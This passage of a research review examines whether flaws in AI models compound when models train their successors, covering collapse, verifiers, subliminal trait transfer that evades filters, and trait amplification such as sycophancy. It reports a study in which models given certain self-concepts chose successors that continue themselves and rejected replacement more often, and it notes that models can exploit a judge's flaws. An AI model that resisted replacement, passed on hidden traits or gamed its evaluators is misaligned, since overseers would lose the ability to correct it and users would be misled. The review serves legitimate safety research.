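The main measure was compositional structure, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar forms. "Anna sent a letter to Paul" and "The chef passed a plate to the waiter", for example, describe the same kind of event with the same grammatical pattern. The score is a correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form, and human text scores 0.43. For LLaMA-2, the results were:

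| Generation | No filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

With the random filter, the score ended at 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from the score without a filter, so discarding 30% of the text did not help by itself. Mistral's results were similar, with a peak of 0.48 without a filter and a final score of 0.47 with the quality filter.

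The researchers explain the rise and fall with the theory of iterated learning. Regular patterns are easier to learn, so language first becomes more systematic. If nothing rewards successful communication, simplification continues until it removes distinctions that carry meaning. As a control, they started another chain from artificial text that was already as regular as they could make it. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 in the third generation and then fell to 0.33. They take this as evidence that the initial rise in the first chain is more than a clean-up of messy text, although the control's rise was small.

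The researchers measured the text after filtering, so some of the quality filter's advantage could come from the latest round of filtering alone. But the advantage grew from 0.01 after one generation to 0.17 after ten, which suggests that most of it built up through training. A separate test of how well the models handled new combinations of familiar words supports this. Accuracy ended at 41% with the quality filter, whereas without a filter it rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%.

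Even with the quality filter, the share of irregular verb forms fell by 15.3%, compared with 42.7% without it, and the filtered text was more systematic than human text. The evaluator was a larger model from the same family as the LLaMA model it evaluated, but a check with an unrelated model, Flan-T5-XL, confirmed the effect.

### Tests and proofs

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide self-improvement, from formal verifiers (the strongest) to a model's assessment of itself (the weakest). They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest with formal verifiers and weakens down the ranking.

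If a formal verifier such as a proof checker accepts a proof, the statement it proves follows from the stated axioms, assuming the checker has no bugs. But that statement may not express the question people meant to ask. Software tests guarantee less, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

If a model solves a share $p$ of problems, and a test accepts all correct programs and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

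$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 20\%$ and $f = 5\%$, 83% of the accepted programs are correct. On harder problems, where $p$ is 1%, only 17% are. Repeating the test won't help if the next model copies the accepted programs exactly, because every remaining wrong program already passes it. Further progress requires new tests or a model that generalises beyond what it copied.

Even a perfect check can only choose among the answers a model produces. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies this limit in linear regression, using a verifier that measures every error exactly and accepts answers within a threshold $\delta$ of the truth. Suppose a model's numerical answers are 1 unit too high on average, and $\delta$ is also 1. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the accepted ones are still about 0.84 units too high on average. With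 a standard deviation of 2, they are only 0.08 units too high, because the model produces many answers on both sides of the truth. A loop with a good checker can therefore benefit from more randomness in sampling, up to a point.

Sheen and Zhou prove that if the threshold is small enough compared with the randomness, each round shrinks the model's original error by a roughly constant factor. But a tighter threshold also leaves fewer examples, and when developers update only some of the model's weights, errors in the frozen weights also affect which examples pass. The total error can then fall at first and rise again as the threshold tightens.

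A check for correctness also does not constrain traits unrelated to correctness. If two correct proofs differ only in style, the checker accepts both, so style can still drift or narrow.

### Correcting the samples

Developers can also repair flawed outputs instead of discarding them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, define an ideal correction of strength $\gamma$ as

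$$\pi_\gamma p_\theta = \frac{p_\theta + \gamma\,p_{\theta^*}}{1+\gamma}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the current model's distribution and $p_{\theta^*}$ is that of the best model possible with the same design. At $\gamma = 1$, half of the corrected data effectively comes from the best model.

In their loop, each generation continues from the previous weights and trains on the original real data plus $\lambda$ corrected examples per real one. If the best model matches reality exactly, their theorem says that the distance from the best weights shrinks each generation by a factor of

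$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

apart from a remaining error due to finite data and imperfect training. At $\lambda = 0.4$, up to 1.7% of the initial distance remains after ten generations without correction, and 0.0017% with $\gamma = 1$.

The theorem assumes that the first model is close to the best one, that each generation trains on more real than synthetic data, and that the correction points towards the best model. In practice nobody has such a correction, so Gillman and colleagues approximated one for computer-generated human movement by passing each sample through a physics simulator. After 50 generations, the uncorrected model produced motion that didn't match its text prompts and violated the laws of physics, while the corrected model's motion was still high-quality.

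The correction worked even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The simulator supplied knowledge of physics but not of what the prompt asked for. It could make a jump physically plausible when the user had requested a walk, so the original labelled movements still mattered for matching movements to prompts.

### References that are too narrow

A filter that compares outputs with real data can do harm if the real data covers only part of what the model should learn. Qiao and colleagues give the example of hospitals or banks that cannot pool their records. Each would judge synthetic data against its own cases and discard valid examples of conditions or customers it rarely sees.

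One analysis covers a loop that keeps all its data and always selects the samples closest to a fixed target. For bell-curve data, the average moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, whereas without selection the same loop would keep some variance indefinitely. Keeping old data slows this kind of collapse but doesn't prevent it. The variance falls as a power law, $t^{-\psi}$, where $t$ is the number of generations and a larger $\psi$ means faster loss. If $\psi$ is 0.5, the variance falls tenfold whenever the number of generations grows a hundredfold.

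Qiao and colleagues then trained image generators for ten rounds, selecting one in four outputs each time. They divided the real images unevenly among ten holders, so that each holder's set gave a distorted picture of the whole. The table shows image error, where lower is better:

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
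| Closest to the average of one holder's images | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the variation in one holder's images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Combined references from all holders | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On both sets of objects, using one holder's images as the reference for selection was worse than choosing at random. The same methods helped when the researchers divided the images evenly, which suggests that the problem was information missing from the references. They also helped with faces, probably because even a skewed collection shows what most faces have in common. The combined references did best on all three datasets, and building them doesn't require the holders to share their raw images.

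### Curation across several models

In Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, a single model trained on data curated by users produces outputs that match their preferences more and more closely. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when models train on one another's outputs.

One experiment used two image generators, one trained on images curated for warm colours and the other on images curated for cool colours. Half of each training set was real and half was curated. Adding curated images to raise their share to 60% for the warm model improved its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, the same change lowered the score, because more of the added images reflected the preference for cool colours.

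Curation can also backfire through side effects. Imagine that choosing the best captions adds 1 point to a text model's accuracy in each round but removes 1 point of detail. An image model trained on less detailed captions makes vaguer pictures, and the text model then learns from those. Let $A$ and $D$ be the resulting changes in accuracy and detail:

$$D_{t+1} = 0.5D_t - 1, \qquad A_{t+1} = 0.8D_t + 1$$

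Detail settles 2 points below its original level, and accuracy 0.6 points below, even though the direct effect of curation on accuracy was positive.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model. With their numbers, however, changes grow by a factor of up to 1.64 with each full exchange, so the pair would never settle at the predicted end point. In their larger simulation, which is better evidence, more curation of one model lowered the other's score when the two influenced each other strongly. They found no such harm in language models. Two small Qwen models' scores on their own tasks barely changed when each trained only on the other's kind of material.

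### Verifiers trained in the same loop

A verifier can start with useful outside information and lose it by learning from the models it checks. Suppose again that the true value is 10% and the verifier's estimate is 12%, but that the model starts at 20% and moves halfway towards the verifier in each round. If the verifier stays fixed, the model converges to 12%. If the verifier also moves a tenth of the way towards the model in each round, both converge to 13.3%, so they agree but are further from the true value than the verifier was at the start.

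A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement. Chen and colleagues say the greatest safety risk comes from closed loops that also change their own evaluators. Freezing the judge keeps it from moving towards the model, but the model can still learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with fresh human labels or new test results would help reveal both problems. A second judge trained on the same model's outputs may miss the same errors.

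### Which tasks have cheap outside checks

Computer programs, formal proofs and database queries are the easiest outputs to check, because a computer can run the program or query, or verify the proof. Simulators can easily check some physical tasks, but only the aspects they represent. Summaries are only partly checkable. In a 15-round experiment by Yi and colleagues, selecting the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones improved a small model before its score levelled off, but word overlap is a crude measure of whether a summary is accurate or readable.

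Prose has no comparable test. A program can check spelling, length or whether required facts appear, but it takes a reader to judge whether a passage is moving or dull. A model that revises prose also tends to move it towards its own way of writing. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which this happened. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent.

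Judgements about a model's character are even harder to check. It may take many conversations to tell whether an assistant is honest, kind or merely agreeable, and a user who enjoys flattery may reward it. Developers can test parts of this, for example by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. But people can reasonably disagree about how bluntly a model should deliver bad news, and if the previous model decides, its preferences pass to the next model.

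## Do flaws in a model's values grow across generations?

Here, a model's values are its stable tendencies in how it treats people and what it tries to achieve, whether or not it has human-like motives. In a self-referential loop, each model helps to form the values of the next, so a slight flaw, such as a habit of flattering users or a faint prejudice against some group, might pass from model to model and get worse. Researchers have tested the steps of this argument separately, with mixed results. Traits can pass between models in ways that reviewers would probably miss, but over several generations they usually fade or hold steady unless something favours them.

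### The compounding argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Today's model has a rare or slight flaw.
2. Its outputs carry the flaw, whether they are examples, labels or decisions about which text to keep.
3. Filters and human reviewers miss it.
4. The next model acquires it at least as strongly.
5. Nothing later corrects it.

If all this happens in every generation, the argument goes, the flaw grows until it does serious harm.

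Versions of this argument have circulated on AI alignment forums since the first experiments with model-written feedback. Pope and two colleagues gave a worked example in a research agenda on AIs that improve other AIs. A model with a small bias against a demographic group filters "factually implausible" texts out of the training data. It removes slightly too many favourable texts about the group and keeps slightly too many hostile ones. The next model learns from this more hostile collection, becomes more biased and filters more heavily. In this example the flaw spreads even if the model writes no training text.

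In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warned that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Anthropic presents this as one of several possibilities, and says that how alignment would turn out in such a future is among the things it is least certain about.

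Strictly, the five premises guarantee only that the flaw persists, because "at least as strongly" includes "equally strongly". Whether it grows depends on how much of it each generation passes on. While a flaw is rare, its share of outputs roughly follows

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + u$$

where $r$ combines the effects of filtering, training and later correction, and $u$ is the amount that each round of training introduces afresh. In terms of the one-habit equation, $r$ is about $1 + s - a$ if the outside information is free of the flaw. Suppose a chain starts with no flaw and each round introduces it in one output in 10,000:

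| $r$ | After 10 generations | After 30 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.02% | Stays at 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 0.07% | 0.10% | Stays at 0.10% |
| 1.0 | 0.10% | 0.30% | Rises steadily |
| 1.2 | 0.26% | About 12% | Rises faster and faster until it is common |

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether $r$ is above or below 1. If each generation inherits flaws perfectly, they accumulate only slowly, but a rare flaw with a modest advantage in each generation eventually becomes common.

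### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Reviewers can remove a flaw only if they can see it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Their main experiments used an OpenAI fine-tuning service that no longer exists, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic design with public models:

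1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued sequences of numbers, producing 30,000 continuations.
3. A filter removed anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these numbers.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a control student, which had learned from numbers written without the instruction.

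Training on the numbers made Qwen2.5-7B name several of the target animals more often. The effect was larger for politicians. After learning from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

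van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a filter of that kind would have been useless. Better detection may be possible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning in eight further tasks, and presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the student worse at the task.

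Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain how numbers can carry a preference. It covers a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's training has changed those weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Its output on some input then changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of small weight changes on that output. The student now takes one small training step to match the teacher's output. With a squared-error loss, the step is proportional to $J^\top J \Delta$, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

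$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input. Matching the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the part of the change that made the teacher favour pandas. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix $J'$ replaces the first $J$, and the overlap $\Delta^\top J'^\top J\,\Delta$ can be positive, negative or zero.

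The theorem covers a single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the overlap lasts throughout training. The experiment used a small image classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The overlap was tiny but persistent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. Removing the overlapping part from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

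How much of a flaw passes on also depends on which outputs the student learns from. In one experiment in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), the teacher confused trousers with sandals in a clothing task but read digits normally, and the student learned to match only its digit outputs. A very narrow conventional student network made the clothing error about 41% as often as its teacher, while two image networks of a more usual design hardly made it at all.

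### How fragile the hidden channel is

Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A company that trains on a rival's outputs is therefore mostly safe from it, but a reset loop is vulnerable because successive generations start from identical weights. The condition fails if a company pretrains a new base model for each release. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

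*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student learns a shift in its internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Adding this shift by hand to an untrained copy also produces the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift did not produce the preference, and subliminal learning failed too. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why traits rarely cross between them. Adding OLMo's own direction for a trait made OLMo, another public model, worse at predicting number sequences that Qwen had written under the same trait.

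The same study found subliminal learning only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) reports a similar result. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of the add-on matrices and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student trained on the outputs of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt. OpenAI did not disclose how its service fine-tuned models, so the original results with its models don't settle whether full fine-tuning can transmit traits.

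These experiments show that a trait can survive a filter that removes every visible sign of it. They are much weaker evidence that the trait grows across generations. Each experiment covered a single generation, and most used teachers with an extreme and artificial preference. The theorem describes a student that moves towards its teacher, and it gives no reason to expect the student to move past it.

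### Traits hidden in a judge's scores

A judge model can pass on a trait to the model it scores without writing any text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen student models write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal added. It scored each list, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring lists more likely. For comparison, a second student started from the same weights but had a judge that preferred a different animal.

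The researchers ran 48 combinations of model, animal pair, type of list and way of creating the preference, and excluded two because too few of the lists were valid. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved clearly towards its judge's animal. The shifts were very small. For scale, Kim and Choi describe a shift that makes the two students' relative odds for the two animals differ by a factor of 1.07. In several combinations with clear transfer, the animals the students named hardly changed. But judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers did pass these traits on to students' answers. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from the other model family.

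A factor of 1.07 is small, but it comes from only 80 training steps. If a continued loop repeated the same shift 30 times, the odds would differ by a factor of almost eight. Nobody knows whether the shifts would compound this way.

How the judge acquired its preference may matter too. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which a judge chose between pairs of answers. The labels had no significant effect when the preference came only from an instruction in the prompt, but more of the preference reached the student when earlier training had built it into the judge. Flaws in a model's values would usually come from training, so tests that create a flaw with an instruction may understate the risk.

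### Seven traits over several generations

Roe and colleagues tested whether traits grow when models train on their predecessors' outputs. They gave a starting model one of seven traits: a mystical and effusive manner they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale of 1 to 100, and the researchers applied their 15-point threshold for amplification to each run.

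The fine-tuning experiments were mostly reset loops, in which each generation learned from its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. They rarely grew, and whether they did depended on tiny details. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when 24 examples had been used to create it, but fell almost to zero by the sixth generation when the number was 26. Larger datasets made traits more stable but did not make them grow, and some traits persisted for 20 generations.

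The document experiments imitated, on a small scale, pretraining on AI-written web pages. Models continued neutral openings such as a headline about a science competition, and the next generation trained on the resulting documents. Of 270 runs, 12 amplified a trait: bliss in five, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each generation learned from 30 documents but not when it learned from 50.

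The researchers reran fine-tuning runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. In one set they kept the original starting model, which already had the trait, and in the other they retrained that model too.

| Trait | Amplified again, same starting model | Amplified again, starting model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, reset loop | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
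| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All runs | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The single success among the retrained models probably understates how often traits can grow. Hopelessness appeared suddenly as the number of examples increased, so a retrained model often failed to acquire it, and there was then nothing to amplify. The high rate for hopelessness with the original model suggests a real tendency in that model.

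Preference training did amplify traits when each generation continued from the previous one. Bliss and superstitious optimism rose steadily across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the maximum, while contempt for humanity rose moderately and misalignment only slightly. When each generation restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing, which is consistent with the formula for preference training. In the one exception, growth ended after the second generation. Continued training alone was not enough to cause amplification, since a continued version of the document experiment produced none.

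The preference experiment always ranks the previous generation's answer above the initial model's. Because the previous generation shows more of the trait, this rule builds in the preference that makes the trait grow. The experiment therefore shows what happens to successive models if users or judges consistently favour a trait, but not whether they would. Sycophancy is an obvious candidate for such a trait, since people may well prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

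Roe and colleagues also found that amplification usually damaged the model, which they see as a natural protection. A company would notice the damage before releasing the model. The most optimistic model ended up writing little but lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. The protection was weaker in continued preference training, where sentences became much shorter but the judge still rated most answers as coherent. It was weakest for sycophancy, where amplified models wrote fluent praise for people who planned to stop taking medication or max out their credit cards.

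The experiments were small. Most generations learned from tens or hundreds of examples, all the prompts were single questions or openings, and the models came from only two families, Qwen and Llama. With a 15-point threshold, the study could also easily miss the kind of flaw that the compounding argument describes. Suppose 1% of answers show a flaw and its odds grow by 20% in each generation. After six generations, about 3% of answers would show it. If flawed answers score 100 and all others score 1, the average would rise by only 2 points, and the run would count as stable. At the same rate, nearly half the answers would show the flaw after 25 generations.

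### When users' views follow the model's

Human feedback could correct a flaw that earlier filters missed. In the goblin case, OpenAI first looked into the habit after users complained about the model's manner. But this protection weakens if people come to share the model's outlook. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with more confidence, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. This could make a false belief so dominant that later evidence cannot dislodge it.

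In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes new measurements and also consults the AI, whose estimate combines those of all the users. The AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of $\lambda_2$. The users mistake the AI's answer for independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier views.

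If the AI's confidence rises by $q$, each user's rises by $\lambda_2 q$. The AI then takes in this increase from all $N-1$ users, so its own confidence rises again by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q$$

With 100 users, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$, the factor in front of $q$ is 2. Confidence then doubles every two rounds, while real evidence arrives at a constant rate. Early measurement errors are counted repeatedly, and later measurements are too few to outweigh them. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone settles on a false value if the factor is above 1 and on the true value if it is 1 or less.

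With many users, the factor exceeds 1 even if trust is low. But the paper notes that people trust each individual opinion less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against amplification. The proof also assumes that users never learn to discount an adviser that repeats their own views.

In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with different opinions on political and social questions, and another copy played an expert who summarised what they thought. On one question, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and had almost fully converged after 200 rounds. No model's weights changed, so this is evidence about conversation rather than training. Language models may also defer to an expert more readily than people do.

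The study's real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. The timing fits the hypothesis, but the new versions might also have attracted different users or tasks. In some cases variety rose over time, which the researchers think may reflect people finding more uses for the models.

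Users who pick up a model's habits, even slowly, can undo the protection that human data provides. In the earlier example with $s = 0.2$ and $a = 0.3$, human text brought a habit down from 10% to about 5%. Suppose instead that the habit's level in human text, which starts at 2%, moves a fifth of the way towards the model's level in each generation. The model's level dips slightly at first, then reaches 16% after ten generations and 32% after 20. Human data still makes up the same share of the training signal, but it is no longer independent of the model.

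### What models choose for their successors

A model that influences its successor's training might also protect its own flaws from correction. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether this depends on what a model regards as itself. They fine-tuned five public models on short dialogues that defined "I" as one of five things: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

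The researchers then described a situation in which the model had built a more capable successor and was about to retire, with a backup kept. It had to choose whether the successor would be its own continuation, would put the old model's instructions first, or would follow the operator, meaning the people in charge of it. The table shows how often each kind of model chose each option:

| What "I" refers to | Continuation of the model | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
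|---|---|---|---|
| No added definition | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Models without an added definition of themselves almost always left decisions about the successor to the operator. This changed only when a model identified with something a successor could share, such as a goal. Some of these definitions also made models less willing to accept correction. Models that identified with their preferences rejected proposals to replace them 24 percentage points more often than before, and those that identified with their goal rejected a new goal 8 points more often.

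In another scenario, Hao and Ho asked the unmodified models to set a successor's preferences, and the models chose to keep their own in 98% of responses. This complicates the earlier reassuring result, but none of the four options left the decision to the operator, so the choice may show only that models favour continuity when they have to decide.

All of these were hypothetical multiple-choice questions with no real successor to train, and the researchers trained each variant only once. The results show that a modest change in training can lead a model to say it wants to pass itself on, but not that it would act on that wish. Whether passing on its values does harm also depends on the values. A model that was reliably honest and made its successor equally honest would be doing what its developers want.

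### Could a good model correct its successor?

The opposite argument is that flaws shrink across generations, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A model that occasionally flatters users may still recognise flattery. If it labels its successor's training data, it will select against its own lapses, so $r$ falls below 1 and each generation behaves better than the last. A model also labels more consistently than a group of people. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that training on human feedback depends on people recognising good performance, which becomes doubtful as tasks get harder, while AI feedback may extend to harder tasks.

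Constitutional AI provides some of the best evidence that flaws can shrink, because a model's criticisms of its own answers helped to produce a much less harmful successor. In the Google comparison, evaluators also rated the model trained on AI labels harmless more often than the one trained on human labels. In both cases, people gave the AI judge written instructions on what to look for. Neither project ran for enough generations to show whether the improvement would last.

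Models can also help find better methods of correction. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale production models. The result suggests that models can speed up research into supervision, but it provides little evidence about whether they judge character well.

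Anthropic's evidence on code review is a closer parallel to labelling. A retrospective analysis found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service, all of which human engineers had missed. The reviewer would have improved on human review alone, but most of the bugs would still have got through. Engineers can also eventually observe a bug's consequences, whereas a subtle flaw in values may have none that anyone traces back to it.

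Alongside its warning, Anthropic describes a hopeful future in which models are well enough aligned to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop development if they cannot. Both the warning and the hope could be partly right, because a model's judgement should work well on some flaws and not on others. Suppose 0.9% of a model's outputs fall short of standards that it applies correctly as a judge, and another 0.1% meet standards that are themselves wrong. If the judge catches 90% of the first kind in each generation, almost none will remain after five generations. The second kind will pass every time, and will multiply if the judge rates these outputs above the alternatives.

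The flaws left after the overall rate fell tenfold would all be ones that this line of models cannot recognise. A developer who saw the rate fall could still reasonably conclude that self-correction was working. Finding the remaining flaws would take a judge with different blind spots, such as people who have not adopted the model's views or a model with a different origin.
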